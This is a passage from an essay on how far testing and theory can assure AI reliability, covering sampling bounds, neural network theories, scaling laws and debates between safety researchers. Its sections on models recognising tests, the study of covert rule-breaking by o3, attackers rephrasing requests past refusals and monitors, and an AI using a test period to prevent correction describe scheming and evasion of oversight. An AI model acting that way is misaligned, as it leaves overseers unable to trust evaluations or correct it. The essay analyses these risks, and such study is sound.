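Finding and fixing faults during testing improves reliability more and more slowly, because the most frequent faults tend to appear first and the rest are increasingly hard to find. In Littlewood and Strigini's figures for a military-style command and control system, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, but the average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold.

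Voting also helps less with software than with hardware, even if separate teams write different programs for the same task. Suppose three such programs each fail once in 10,000 hours. If they failed independently, two would fail together about three times in 100 million hours. Butler and Finelli point out that the true rate could be one in 100,000 hours, over 300 times higher, and a year of testing would probably not reveal it. Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than would be expected if the versions failed independently. One reason is that an input difficult for one team is often difficult for the others.

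In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) denied that their earlier work had set a fixed limit on what tests can show. Faster computers can now simulate far more hours of operation, but the result is only as trustworthy as the simulator and the program that checks each answer. If there is a 1% chance that the checking program misses the important failures, no number of passed tests can justify more than 99% confidence.

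These limits apply to theory-based design too, since the developers of flight software usually understand how it should work. Strong prior evidence can make up for a shortage of tests, but only if it is sound. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, writes that expensive analyses supporting claims of extremely rare accidents are "so often wrong".

### Worden's argument

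The flight-software papers argue that there are limits to how low a failure rate testing can establish. In *AI and World Models*, Robert Worden (2026) makes the much stronger claim that an engineer can learn nothing from a large neural network passing a test about how it will behave in any other case.

Ten successful tests, he says, reveal little by themselves about the thousands of cases that will arise in use. Engineers run them to check a theory of the device, an account that predicts its output for any input. Once the tests have confirmed the theory, the engineers use it to predict the untested cases.

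Worden's next premise is that tests can confirm only a fairly simple theory. A complicated theory has many adjustable details, so it can fit a few results by luck. He compares the information in the theory with the information in the data it explains, both measured in bits, and holds that there is reason to believe the theory only if the data contain more.

Worden then argues that a large neural network has no simple theory. The only complete account of it is a list of billions of connection weights, and the only way to get a prediction from that list is to run the network. An engineer can't use the list to prove that some kind of output will never occur. Worden concludes that test results can't be extrapolated to untested cases, and that more training makes the problem worse because it adds to what the theory must describe.

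Worden gives the example of a program that multiplies whole numbers by looking up the answers in a huge table of unknown origin. The program passes 120 tests, but he says this shows only that 120 entries are correct, and any other entry might be wrong. People trust a pocket calculator because its designers can prove from a theory that its method works for every pair of numbers.

### Testing the table

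Suppose the table covers every pair of numbers from 0 to 999, a million entries in all. If the tester chose her 120 pairs at random, the 3/n bound applies, and she can say with 95% confidence that at most 2.5% of the entries are wrong. With 3,000 random tests, the figure falls to 0.1%. She needs no theory of the table for this, because random selection makes the tested entries representative of the rest. Worden's conclusion is too strong as stated.

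Worden anticipates part of this reply in a footnote. A tester might start with some probability that the table is correct and raise it after each success, but Worden objects that the starting probability is unknown and might be tiny. This is a good objection to claiming that every entry is correct, because a table with a single error would almost certainly also pass 3,000 tests. But a user may only need to know how often the table is wrong, which the 3/n bound limits without a starting probability.

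Worden's own exceptions also point to the weakness in his argument. He accepts that a neural network in a self-driving taxi is safe if the taxi has better expected safety than human drivers and nobody can sabotage it. The obvious way to check the first condition is to count crashes and extrapolate to future journeys. Waymo's record is evidence that this can work. But the record covers the whole car, including its sensors and any conventional software that limits what the networks can do, so Worden could fairly say it doesn't show that a network alone is reliable.

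However, a table that meets the bound on average error can still be useless for some purposes. A rate of 0.1% allows 1,000 wrong entries, and they could all be in one row. Suppose every product with 365 as the first number is wrong. There is about a 5% chance that 3,000 random tests would miss that row entirely. A hotel that uses the table to turn daily costs into annual ones would then get every answer wrong, even though the tester's claim about the average was true.

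### Rare cases, attackers and new conditions

Distribution shift also weakens the bound. If 1% of future cases are of a kind missing from the tester's sample, like the strong storms removed from FourCastNet's training data, the upper bound on the failure rate after 3,000 clean tests rises from 0.1% to about 1.1%.

The 3/n bound also counts every failure equally, however serious. A failure rate below 1 in 1,000 may be acceptable if a chatbot's failures are wrong dates. But if the chatbot has ten million conversations a day and one in a million leads to serious harm, ten will do so each day. Thousands of random tests would almost certainly include no such case.

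Testing shows even less when a system has attackers, because they don't choose inputs at random. Suppose one request in a million gets a system to reveal private data. A tester who tries 3,000 random requests has a 0.3% chance of finding one. An attacker whose program sends a million has a 63% chance, and after one success she can repeat the request or publish it. From then on, the frequency of such requests in the tester's sample has little to do with how often the system fails.

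Running more tests of the same kind is an inefficient way to address these problems. A tester can instead sample rare conditions on purpose, for example by running half her trials at night even if only a tenth of journeys take place then. She can also hire people to attack the system. But she has to know which conditions to include. And if the hired attackers fail, their attempts are still not a random sample of what future attackers will try.

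### Systems that recognise a test

A steel beam behaves the same way in a laboratory as it does in a bridge under the same load, but some systems behave differently when they are being tested. In 2015, American regulators announced that Volkswagen had sold diesel cars with software that detected an official emissions test and reduced pollution during it. More tests of the same kind would only have produced more passing results.

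Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software deliberately, but a language model might learn to distinguish tests from real use without anyone intending it. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) measured this ability in several models, using 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the human judges and 50% for guessing.

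That result shows that a model can recognise tests when asked, but not that it acts differently because of them. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), by researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI, provides more direct evidence. The researchers trained OpenAI's o3 model not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking rules, and the rate of such actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the model's written reasoning often mentioned that it might be in a test, and the researchers found that this awareness reduced covert actions. They therefore could not rule out that it explained part of the improvement. Both studies used models from 2025, and newer models may differ in either direction.

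If a model can recognise tests, the 3/n bound can be far too low. Suppose a model recognises 90% of tests, behaves well in all of those, and treats the rest as real use. Of 3,000 tests without a failure, only 300 are then evidence of how it behaves in use, and the bound rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. In practice, the tester doesn't know the 90% figure, so she can't make this correction with any confidence. Records from real use, like Waymo's, avoid this problem, but they exist only after the public has been exposed to the risk.

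### Which untested cases resemble the tested ones

Suppose the tester learns that a program filled in the multiplication table using long multiplication. The program multiplies pairs of single digits, of which there are only 100, and adds the results with carrying. If it has 7 × 8 stored as 54, the error will appear in every product that uses that pair. She no longer needs to sample the million entries at random. Multiplying two three-digit numbers uses nine digit pairs, so a dozen or so well-chosen tests can cover all 100, and a few more can check the carrying.

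These tests support a claim about the row for 365, even if none of them came from that row, because its entries use the same digit pairs and carrying as the entries tested. This support depends on the tester's account of how the table was made. If a damaged disk later changed a few entries, her dozen tests would probably miss them, whereas random tests would at least let her put an upper limit on how many had changed.

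Structural engineers rely on a similar account when they test a bridge with loads heavier than its traffic will be. A beam that carries 50 tonnes without damage should also carry 40 because, according to the theory, load causes stress and a lighter load causes less of it. Littlewood and Strigini note that software usually has no such measure of severity. A program can handle 50 requests correctly and still fail on a single request that is arranged differently. They also found no convincing way to measure how similar two programs are, or to judge whether success with an automatic landing system is good evidence about a system that controls the whole flight.

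Only some parts of a driverless car have a theory of this kind. If Waymo takes its cars to a city with snowy winters, its engineers can use the formula for stopping distance to predict that a car with a third of its usual grip will need three times the distance to stop. They have no comparable formula for predicting whether the car's neural networks will recognise a cyclist half hidden by a snowbank.

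## Which theories of AI are precise enough to build on

Engineers can use a formula for stopping distance to predict how a car will brake on roads where nobody has tested it. AI safety researchers have argued for years about whether a theory of intelligence could support similar predictions about AI systems, mostly with theories of ideal reasoning in mind. Theories of neural networks, the systems that companies train, are a better test of this because engineers have already used some of them to plan expensive training runs.

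### Momentum and fitness

The AI researcher Richard Ngo introduced the phrase "realism about rationality" in September 2018, according to *Something like realism about rationality*, a wiki page on the dispute. He compared momentum, which physicists can define in a short equation and prove things about, with evolutionary fitness. Fitness is as central to biology as momentum is to physics, but nobody can write a simple equation that gives an animal's fitness from its traits, because fitness depends on the whole animal and its surroundings. Realists about rationality think intelligence is more like momentum, whereas Ngo thought it was more like fitness.

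He was explaining his doubts about research at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Researchers there studied how an ideal agent should make decisions, reason about things that did not happen, and judge mathematical claims it has not had time to prove. They called this work highly reliable agent design.

Abram Demski, who worked on these problems, agreed with Ngo that rationality was closer to evolutionary fitness. But he pointed out that biologists still benefit from the theory of evolution, and thought AI safety researchers needed something comparable. riceissa's *Plausible cases for HRAD work, and locating the crux* (2020) includes his remark that safety work seemed fairly hopeless while people remained so confused about agency. He and Ngo therefore disagreed more about the value of an inexact theory of intelligence than about the nature of intelligence itself.

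In a comment on Altair's *Agent foundations* (2025), an essay about this kind of research, Ngo later wrote that his position had shifted dramatically and that he now held something very close to the view he had criticised. The arguments against that view therefore can't rely on his support, and the most useful one came from someone else.

### Shah's argument from layers

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, replaced the question of whether rationality is "real" with one about construction. A programmer who writes x + y in Python can assume that the result will be the sum, without thinking about how the processor stores numbers. Python depends on lower-level software, which depends on logic gates, and nobody could explain a search engine by talking only about gates. Shah's argument runs roughly as follows:

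1. People build complicated systems as layers of abstraction.
2. A theory can support two or more further layers only if its predictions are very precise.
3. Theories of rational agency will always be relatively imprecise.
4. Real AI systems are at least two layers away from those theories.

He concluded, with low confidence, that such theories would do little to make real AI systems safe. He thought imprecise theories could still be useful. Someone who knows only roughly how evolution works can see why overusing antibiotics breeds resistant bacteria, because that conclusion follows from the theory in one step.

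The number of layers might matter so much because errors compound from one layer to the next. Suppose a basic operation gives a wrong answer once in a million uses. A function that uses it 1,000 times fails about once in 1,000 calls, which is still usable. But a program that calls the function 1,000 times fails 63% of the time, which is too often to be useful.

riceissa notices that Shah uses "layers" in two senses. Logic gates are part of the computer that runs a search engine, but nobody proposes to make an AI system out of theorems about ideal agents. MIRI's theories would influence people who work on machine learning, who would then build the AI. riceissa calls these steps levels of indirection. The calculation above does not apply to them directly, since an idea can pass through several people and still be useful. It can also lose its guarantee on the way, as happened to the users of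 verified software whose networks did not behave as the proofs assumed.

### Error bars

Daniel Filan, who also works on AI safety, objected that people have built successfully on rather vague theories. His examples were management advice, which he understood to raise the productivity of companies in developing countries, and the political theory behind the American constitution. Shah replied that these were cases of building one layer up.

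Filan's better objection was that computers work even though the simple theory of logic gates is not exactly true. Transistors sometimes fail, but the layers above allow for some failures. He thought any theory with known error bars could support further layers in the same way. In the example above, suppose the programmer runs the function three times and takes the majority answer. If the failures are independent and the vote itself is reliable, the function fails about three times in a million, and the program fails 0.3% of the time instead of 63%. Filan accepted that each extra layer makes this harder, so builders would prefer the lowest layers to be exact.

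David Manheim, commenting on riceissa's summary, wrote that Newtonian physics is less precise than quantum theory, but physicists can move from one to the other because they know how much precision they lose. He thought economists were right to prefer a model of perfectly rational people to more realistic psychology, since they can at least begin to estimate how wrong the simple model is.

The example of thin cylinders supports Filan and Manheim. The classical theory overestimated the strength of some of them by a factor of four or more, but engineers still used it to build rocket tanks because tests had shown how large its error could be. An imprecise theory can also be fit to build on if its error has been measured and the design can accommodate the margin that error requires.

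Shah agreed that error bars would help, but said he would be surprised if a mathematical theory of rationality had tight ones. Even theories of how neural networks generalise from their training data lacked them, except in special cases far from the main successes of deep learning.

The formula from learning theory given earlier shows the difficulty, because its margin of error ε grows with the number N of rules that a program chooses among. For a small network with a million weights (adjustable constants), each stored in 16 bits, N is 2^16,000,000. With 60,000 examples and a 5% chance of exceeding the margin, ε is about 9.6, or 960 percentage points. An error rate can't exceed 100%, so the formula puts no useful limit on this network's error.

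Researchers have made such bounds much tighter by showing that trained networks are simpler than they look. If a method chosen in advance can compress the same network to 8,000 bits, the network is one of only 2^8,000 candidates, and ε falls to about 21 percentage points. In 2017 Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy used a related method on networks that sorted handwritten digits into two groups. They guaranteed an error rate below about 16% for a slightly randomised network whose actual error rate was about 3%. Sanae Lotfi and colleagues later used compression to obtain bounds guaranteeing that language models do better than guessing.

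Shah's remark about tight bounds is therefore less true than it was in 2020, but a simple test still gives a builder a smaller error bar. If she keeps 10,000 examples out of training and measures the error on them, the formula with N = 1 gives an ε of 1.4 percentage points, whatever the size of the network. Both methods assume that future cases come from the same source as the examples, so neither covers an attacker or a new kind of storm.

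### Few assumptions, or the right ones

Demski did not think safety required accurate predictions. In computer security, he pointed out, a good argument rests on a few assumptions, each very likely to be true, and does not need an exact model of the attacker. Similarly, a designer using the small-gain theorem needs only a bound on the model's error. Shah replied that the assumptions have to be about the system people actually build, and that nobody could state them for a trained network by reasoning about ideal agents.

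Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical theories of AI safety, compared the theory she wants with computational complexity, the study of how much computation a problem requires. Complexity theory rarely supplies the best program, but cryptographers can learn from it what kind of guarantee to hope for. She also argued that the theory an engineer needs depends on the danger. For example, an aircraft designer worried about lightning needs to understand electromagnetism. Kosoy thinks the danger from AI comes from very general properties of systems that pursue goals.

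In another comment on riceissa's summary, she ranked the results theorists might achieve. The best would be a mathematical definition of a safe AI, a practical algorithm, and a proof or very strong evidence that the algorithm meets the definition. A weaker result would be a proof about an impractical algorithm, with informal reasons to think a practical one behaves similarly. Her example was Q-learning, a trial-and-error learning method that provably finds the best actions if it keeps a separate record for every situation. Deep Q-learning replaces these records with a neural network, and nobody had a comparable proof for it.

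Shah was more optimistic about these plans than about MIRI's work, because the plans concern the system people would eventually build. But a proof about an algorithm gives little assurance about a system that only resembles it. In 1995 Leemon Baird constructed small examples in which Q-learning's estimates grow without limit when a simple formula replaces the full record. Control engineers were similarly surprised to find that the optimal regulator loses its guaranteed margins when a filter has to estimate some of the variables.

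Some mathematical theories describe neural networks themselves, which removes most of the distance that worried Shah. Their record is a way to test the arguments in this exchange, because it shows what a precise theory of a trained system can and can't provide.

### Infinitely wide networks

A simple neural network has a single layer of n neurons:

f(x) = (1/√n) × Σ aⱼ φ(wⱼx)

Here x is the input, aⱼ and wⱼ are the weights of neuron j, and φ is a simple nonlinear function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. Training starts from random weights and repeatedly adjusts each one slightly to reduce the error on the examples.

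Suppose the output for some example is too low by e. A training step at rate η changes each aⱼ by ηeφ(wⱼx)/√n. Together these changes raise the output by

ηe × (1/n) × Σ φ(wⱼx)²

This is an average over the neurons multiplied by ηe, so it is about the same for any large n. But each weight changes less as n grows. In a network with a million neurons, each weight moves only a thousandth as far as it would in a network with one neuron. The input weights wⱼ behave the same way. A very wide network can therefore fit its examples while hardly changing any neuron.

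In 2018 Arthur Jacot, Franck Gabriel and Clément Hongler worked out what happens in the limit of infinite width. For any network trained in tiny steps on squared error, the output for an input x changes at the rate

df(x)/dt = −Σ K(x, xᵢ) × (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)

where the sum runs over the training examples, each with an input xᵢ and a correct answer yᵢ. The number K(x, xᵢ) measures how strongly a correction on example i affects the output for x. In an ordinary network K changes as the weights change, which makes the equation nonlinear. Jacot and his colleagues proved that in the infinite limit K stays fixed throughout training. They named it the neural tangent kernel.

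With K fixed, the equation is linear and anyone can solve it. If there is only one training example, its error shrinks as e^(−Kt), with K short for K(x₁, x₁), and the output for any other input x ends up at

f₀(x) + [K(x, x₁)/K(x₁, x₁)] × (y₁ − f₀(x₁))

where f₀ is the output before training. If the ratio is one half and training raises the output for the example by 10, it raises the output for x by 5. Worden doubted that anyone could predict a large network's behaviour in an untested case except by running it. For an infinitely wide network of this kind, there is a formula that does so.

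But this network does not learn the way useful ones do. In 2019 Sanjeev Arora and colleagues tested the kernel on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs of ten kinds of object, and it classified 77% of them correctly. The corresponding real networks did about six percentage points better, even without the refinements that had already taken other networks above 95%.

The theory leaves out feature learning, the process by which individual neurons come to respond to particular patterns in the input. During training, a real image network develops neurons that respond to edges, textures and shapes, and a language network learns similar internal representations for "Paris" and "Rome". In the infinite limit, each neuron keeps the random pattern it started with, and training only changes how the patterns are combined.

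This can make learning far slower. Suppose the right answer is a cubic function of one weighted sum of 100 inputs. A network that learns the weighted sum has to find about 100 numbers, plus four for the cubic. A method whose features have no preferred direction has to allow for every possible cubic in 100 variables, which involves 171,700 cubic terms, so the method needs very roughly that many examples.

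The mistake resembles Norton's example of the long ellipsoid and the infinite cylinder. The infinitely wide network has an exact solution, but making a real network wider does not necessarily bring it closer to that idealised one, because people scale and train real wide networks so that they keep learning features at any width.

### A limit in which features change

Theorists can take the width to infinity in other ways. In the small network, replace 1/√n with 1/n and multiply the learning rate by n:

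f(x) = (1/n) × Σ aⱼ φ(wⱼx)

The first step now changes each aⱼ by ηeφ(wⱼx), which does not shrink as the network gets wider. The output still rises by ηe times the same average. The error on the example falls equally fast in both networks, but in this one the neurons also change, even in the infinite-width limit.

In 2021 Greg Yang and Edward Hu extended this idea to deep networks. They looked for rules under which every layer's features change as much as possible but stay bounded as the width increases. They called the result the maximal update parametrisation, or μP.

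The central calculation is for a neuron inside the network that adds up n weighted inputs. Its starting weights are random, so positive and negative terms largely cancel and the sum grows like √n. With 10,000 inputs of size 1 and weights of size 1, the sum is typically about 100. A training step changes each weight by an amount that depends on the input it multiplies, so the terms added by the step tend to have the same sign and their sum grows like n, to about 10,000 if the changes are also of size 1. To keep both sums steady as the network gets wider, the starting weights have to shrink as 1/√n and the changes to them as 1/n.

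Developers mostly train language models with Adam, a method that makes each weight's step about as large as the learning rate. An engineer who has found the best learning rate for the inner layers at a width of 256 therefore divides it by 16 to train a network of width 4,096. Otherwise, each step would change a layer's output about 16 times too much. The input and output layers have separate rules.

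This matters because nobody can afford to train a very large model dozens of times to find good settings. In 2022 Yang, Hu and colleagues tuned a model with 40 million parameters (the weights and other learned numbers), then used μP to adjust its settings for a model with 6.7 billion. The large model beat the published results of a GPT-3 model of the same size, and the tuning cost 7% as much as the large training run. As when testing a scale model of a ship in a towing tank, the engineer uses theory to work out which quantities to keep fixed when the size changes.

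Later tests mostly supported the rules but cast doubt on the explanation. In 2024 Lucas Lingle tried them on models of up to 10 billion parameters and found that the best learning rate transferred in most of the important cases. Katie Everett and colleagues tested models of up to 27 billion parameters and found that other ways of scaling a network also allowed transfer if each type of layer had the right learning rate, and that one of them did better than μP.

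In 2025 Nolan Dey and colleagues reported that settings chosen by μP did not carry over when they made a network deeper instead of wider. They added rules for depth, which made training 12–34% more efficient than it was with earlier methods. That year Soufiane Hayou also proved that the best learning rate under μP approaches a fixed value as the width grows, though only for networks without the nonlinear function φ.

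Also in 2025, Atli Kosson and colleagues found that μP's assumption about steps reinforcing each other held only briefly at the start of training. After that, the transfer seemed to depend on weight decay, a standard procedure that keeps shrinking the weights slightly. On this account, μP mainly makes the early steps gentler. An engineer who trusted the original derivation might change the weight decay without realising that the transfer depended on it. Hart-Smith made a similar point about composites, that successful tests of a design don't validate the theory behind it.

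A partly wrong theory can still succeed here because small errors in the learning rate do little harm. Near the best value, the drop in performance grows roughly with the square of the error on a logarithmic scale. If doubling the best rate lowers performance by 0.01, setting it 40% too high lowers performance by only about a quarter as much. Engineers also monitor the large model as it trains, so they can usually stop and restart if training becomes unstable.

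### Scaling laws

Engineers can also forecast a large model's performance by measuring smaller ones and extending the trend. They measure performance by the loss, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token (a word or piece of a word) that came next. A lower loss is better, and a loss of 2 corresponds to a typical probability of e^(−2), or about 14%.

In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted this formula to more than 400 training runs:

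L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training data. The fitted values are E = 1.69, A = 406, B = 411, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. Such formulas are called scaling laws, but they are measured regularities, like a table of wind speeds. Theorists have proposed explanations for the formulas' shape, but the constants come from fitting.

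A developer can use the formula to divide a fixed amount of computing between a larger model and more data. Training takes about 6ND arithmetic operations. If C is the number available, minimising L gives a best model size that grows as

N ∝ C^(β/(α + β))

With these constants the exponent is 0.45, and the team's other two methods gave values near 0.5. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI had found 0.73. With 100 times as much computing, a developer following the 2020 result would make the model 29 times larger, while one using 0.5 would make it ten times larger and train it on much more data.

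DeepMind tested its own result by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Its earlier model, Gopher, had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, using about the same amount of computing. The formula gives a loss of 1.94 for Chinchilla and 1.99 for Gopher, and Chinchilla did better on a wide range of tasks.

Hoffmann and colleagues thought the 2020 result was wrong because of how Kaplan's team had reduced the learning rate during training. In 2024 Tomer Porian and colleagues reproduced the 2020 result and then removed the discrepancy step by step. They found three other causes. Kaplan's team had left out the computation in the final layer, had raised the learning rate too slowly at the start of training for small models, and had not tuned the settings separately for each model size. Adjusting how the learning rate fell was not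 essential to removing the discrepancy.

Tim Pearce and Jinyeop Song, also in 2024, traced much of the difference to the 2020 team's decision not to count the parameters that convert tokens into numbers. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a width of 512 and six layers has about 26 million of these parameters and only 19 million others. In a model with the same vocabulary, a width of 8,192 and 64 layers, they make up less than 1% of the total. Leaving them out hardly matters for large models, but it bends the curve for the small models from which the team extrapolated.

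Even the 2022 constants were less certain than they looked. When Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues recovered the data from the published graphs and fitted the formula again, they obtained E = 1.82 instead of 1.69. The difference is more than twice the predicted gap between Gopher and Chinchilla. It barely affects a forecast for a slightly larger model, but it matters when forecasting where progress will level off, because that forecast depends almost entirely on E.

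Developers have nevertheless made some impressive forecasts. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth as much computing. In 2024 Meta used small runs to choose the size of its largest Llama 3 model. It also forecast the model's score on a set of school science questions, again extrapolating about 10,000-fold, and the model did slightly better than forecast. Companies have more reason to publish successful forecasts than failed ones, so these cases don't show how often the method works.

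Forecasts for particular tasks are less dependable. Nicholas Lourie, Michael Hu and Kyunghyun Cho reviewed published data on such forecasts in 2025 and found that performance followed a predictable curve in only 39% of cases. Small changes to the experiment, such as measuring the loss on different data, could alter the pattern completely.

### Precise about the wrong quantity

The theories of neural networks differ widely in what they predict:

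| Theory | Quantity predicted | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Generalisation bounds | Average error on new cases from the same source | Usually looser than a direct test |
| Neural tangent kernel | Every output of an infinitely wide network | Omits the learning of features |
| μP | How to adjust the learning rate and starting weights for a wider network | Needs extra rules for depth, and its explanation is disputed |
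| Scaling laws | Average loss of a larger model | Unreliable for many individual tasks |

None of these theories predicts what a model will do in a given situation, except the kernel, which describes the wrong network. Nor can we infer this from a low average loss. Suppose that once in a million tokens, a model reaches a point where a wrong continuation would do serious harm. If the probability it gives the right token there falls from 99% to 1%, the loss at that point rises by ln 99, or about 4.6. The average loss rises by less than 0.000005, thousands of times less than the difference between Gopher and Chinchilla. Developers also train a model further to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests, which changes its behaviour in ways the original loss does not measure.

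Shah's premise that people build complicated systems in layers holds for the chips and software on which a network runs. It holds less well for the network itself, because nobody assembles it from parts with known functions. But developers increasingly use a finished model as a component, for example to read invoices for a program that then pays them. They most need to know how often the model goes wrong when they build the layers above it.

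Shah's premise that a supporting theory must be very precise is too strong. The buckling formula was badly wrong and μP may work for the wrong reason, but engineers could build on both because they had measured the error or because the quantity they were setting did not need to be exact. Shah is right that one of these conditions has to hold, since without either it is unsafe to build even one further layer on a theory.

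The premise that theories of rational agency will always be imprecise is an unsettled forecast. Ngo's change of mind and Kosoy's comparison with cryptography are reasons to keep the question open. In the premise's favour, no theory of ideal agents has yet produced numerical predictions about large trained models that engineers rely on as they rely on μP. Demski would answer that he wants clearer concepts first. riceissa lists clearer concepts as a separate case for the research, and a lack of error bars does not count against that case.

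The premise about distance is most convincing for theories of ideal agents, but it does not apply to theories of networks. These start from the system that people build, and several have given useful predictions. For safety, however, they predict the wrong quantity, the loss, and greater precision would not fix that. A company that lets a model approve payments needs a limit on how often the model will approve a fraudulent one, including when the fraudster has studied the model. The company can't derive that limit from the loss, so for now it has to rely on tests, or on controls outside the model that cap the size of a payment.

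## Theory-based and data-driven assurance of deployed AI

A daily cap on payments limits a company's losses if its model approves fraudulent ones. The cap works whether or not anyone understands the model, because the company knows what the harm would be and can measure it in money. But developers also want AI systems to write software, run laboratories and supervise other AI systems. Nobody can list every harm these uses might cause, and some of it could be permanent. Some researchers think people need to understand how such a system works before they rely on it. Others would rely on finding and fixing its failures.

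### Understanding before use

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, worked as a physicist at an engineering firm from 2015 to 2021. His colleagues built guidance systems for submarine-launched missiles and a sensor for a probe that flew through the sun's outer atmosphere. They could not test the sensor there beforehand, but it worked the first time.

Byrnes describes how such teams get this result. They know exactly what the device must do and what temperatures, vibrations and loads it will meet. Their models cover everything from the tolerances of single components to the performance of the whole device. They design tests to produce a lot of data as well as a pass or fail. Suppose a bracket must survive a certain load, and the model predicts that it will bend by 1 millimetre. If it bends by 1.5 millimetres and survives, it passes, but the engineers learn that their model is missing something.

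He thinks developers will need the same depth of understanding for AI systems powerful enough to take control away from people. Put as premises, the argument is:

1. At some point an AI system will have opportunities that no safe test could have offered it.
2. A failure at that point may be irreversible.
3. Safe tests are good evidence about that point only if someone can explain why the system would behave the same way in both situations.
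4. Nobody yet understands large neural networks well enough to explain this.

Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, illustrates the first three with a man called Bob, whom a country is considering as its dictator. The country could try him out as mock dictator of a town, but the townspeople could still overpower him. He could not send the army to intimidate parliament, so his good behaviour would be weak evidence of what he would do with a real army. Tests can reveal something about untested cases, contrary to Worden's claim, but Bob's untested case differs from the tested ones in the respect that matters most.

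Soares's argument also counts against relying on theory. Newton's mechanics passed many tests but gives wrong answers near the speed of light, and he expects a new theory of how AI systems think to be just as fallible when conditions change. He therefore recommends that humanity stop building such systems and look for other routes to a good future.

Satellite navigation shows one way to use a theory that has not yet been tested in real conditions. According to relativity, clocks in GPS orbits run fast by about 38 millionths of a second a day, enough to cause position errors that grow by about 11 kilometres a day. Some of the people involved doubted this. When engineers launched a test satellite in 1977, they included a correction that they could switch on later. They measured the clock for about 20 days and switched the correction on when the prediction proved right to within 1%. They could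 wait because the fast clock did no harm. Soares is worried about AI systems that might use a similar test period to prevent any correction.

### Can anyone write the specification?

Joshua Achiam, later OpenAI's head of mission alignment, thought in 2021 that people who worried about catastrophe from AI were making a serious mistake by rejecting the safety practices of other fields. The next year he urged them to write proper specifications, which he pictured as hundreds of pages setting out, for each area of use, how a system should behave and how much error is acceptable.

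Byrnes agrees that those practices are the least a system needs if it has to work the first time, but doubts that anyone can write the specification. His firm's sensor had to report one quantity at fixed intervals, with limits on noise and drift. An AI system might instead have to build a company like Amazon from nothing, as Jeff Bezos did. When Bezos started in 1994, nobody knew how to run a modern cloud computing business, because nobody had invented one. The system would be valuable because people could not say in advance what it should do.

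Byrnes argues that specifying only what the system must not do doesn't solve the problem, because a capable system that follows the letter of a list will find loopholes, however long the list is. If it follows the spirit, one line telling it not to do bad things would work as well as 300 pages. Either way, nobody knows how to make it comply reliably.

This objection underrates long specifications, which help testers even if they make the system no more obedient. A tester can do little with an instruction to behave well, but a page on medical advice, with examples of questions a model should refer to a doctor, gives her dozens of cases to try. American engineers similarly made pilots' opinions about handling specific enough to test. Some prohibitions also cover things that ordinary software can count and block, such as money leaving an account or connections to an outside network. Byrnes's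 objection is much stronger for prohibitions on deceiving people or abusing their trust, which no simple program can detect.

Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who also works at OpenAI, takes a view closer to Achiam's. In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety*, he points out that the United States runs on hundreds of thousands of pages of laws and regulations, with courts to settle contradictions, rather than on a single principle. He wants AI systems to follow a specification exactly where it is clear, and otherwise to do what ordinary people, like jurors, would find reasonable. But he says nobody yet knows how to ensure this to a chosen level of reliability, or how to find contradictions in a specification automatically.

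Specifications also leave out knowledge that people have never written down. In *Correctness, confidence, and context*, Shaw (2026) recalls visiting a chemical plant that had just moved its monitoring to a central control room and was getting less control than it expected. Experienced operators walking around the plant had been noticing early signs of trouble, such as a whiff of oil or a change of sound. Shaw argues that such knowledge leaves only faint traces in the records that AI models learn from. She also argues that assurances about generative AI can only be probabilistic, because the technology relies on statistical prediction.

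### The case for iteration

Developers who rely on iteration don't need a complete specification at the start, because use will show them what they left out. Their argument also depends on premises:

1. Dangerous failures will appear early, in weaker systems or in limited use.
2. People will notice them, and will be able to recover from the damage.
3. Repairs that work on today's systems will mostly work on later ones.

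Barak gives a reason to believe the last of these. He expects future systems to be largely scaled-up versions of current ones, so lessons from today's systems should carry over. He also doubts that methods that show no sign of working now will work later.

Commercial aviation is the best example of what iteration can achieve. Barak puts the rate of fatal accidents at about one in 16 million flights, but he notes that deaths per kilometre travelled took 50 years to fall about a hundredfold, halving every seven and a half years. He thinks AI developers won't have 50 years. They also have no single outcome to track, such as a safe landing, because a general system can go wrong in as many ways as human intelligence can.

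He would put more effort into detection than prevention because of how the odds change over repeated attempts. If a model refuses 95% of dangerous requests, an attacker who tries 100 different wordings has a 99.4% chance of getting at least one answer. If a monitor flags only 5% of dangerous requests, an attacker who needs 100 answers to finish his project has the same chance of setting off at least one alarm. Both figures assume that the attempts are independent, but an attacker who finds a wording that the monitor misses can use it again. Somebody also has to act on the alarm before the harm occurs.

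In 2022, Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside, who called their approach pragmatic AI safety, also argued that mathematical proofs were unlikely to make deep learning safe because they had done little to make it more capable. One critic answered that theory had guided machine learning for decades, and that learned methods replaced it because they performed better. Safety, the critic argued, might require giving up some performance, just as privacy rules keep useful data out of training. The critic added that researchers had worked out some failures of image classifiers in theory before anyone saw them in real systems.

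The critic is right that the poor performance record of theory-based systems doesn't rule them out. Engineers accept heavier bridges in exchange for safety, and they might accept less capable AI for the same reason. But a theory-based system would still have to be able to do the job, and no hand-designed system uses language nearly as well as a trained one.

Byrnes disputes the premise that failures appear early. If physicists feared that a nuclear bomb might ignite the atmosphere, he says, they would learn little by exploding one with a tenth of the power, then one with a fifth. Small tests would help if something measurable got steadily worse before the disaster, but not if the danger began suddenly at full size. Manhattan Project physicists did consider this danger, and a calculation reassured them by showing that the air would lose energy faster than nuclear reactions could supply it.

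### Automated researchers and ten known failures

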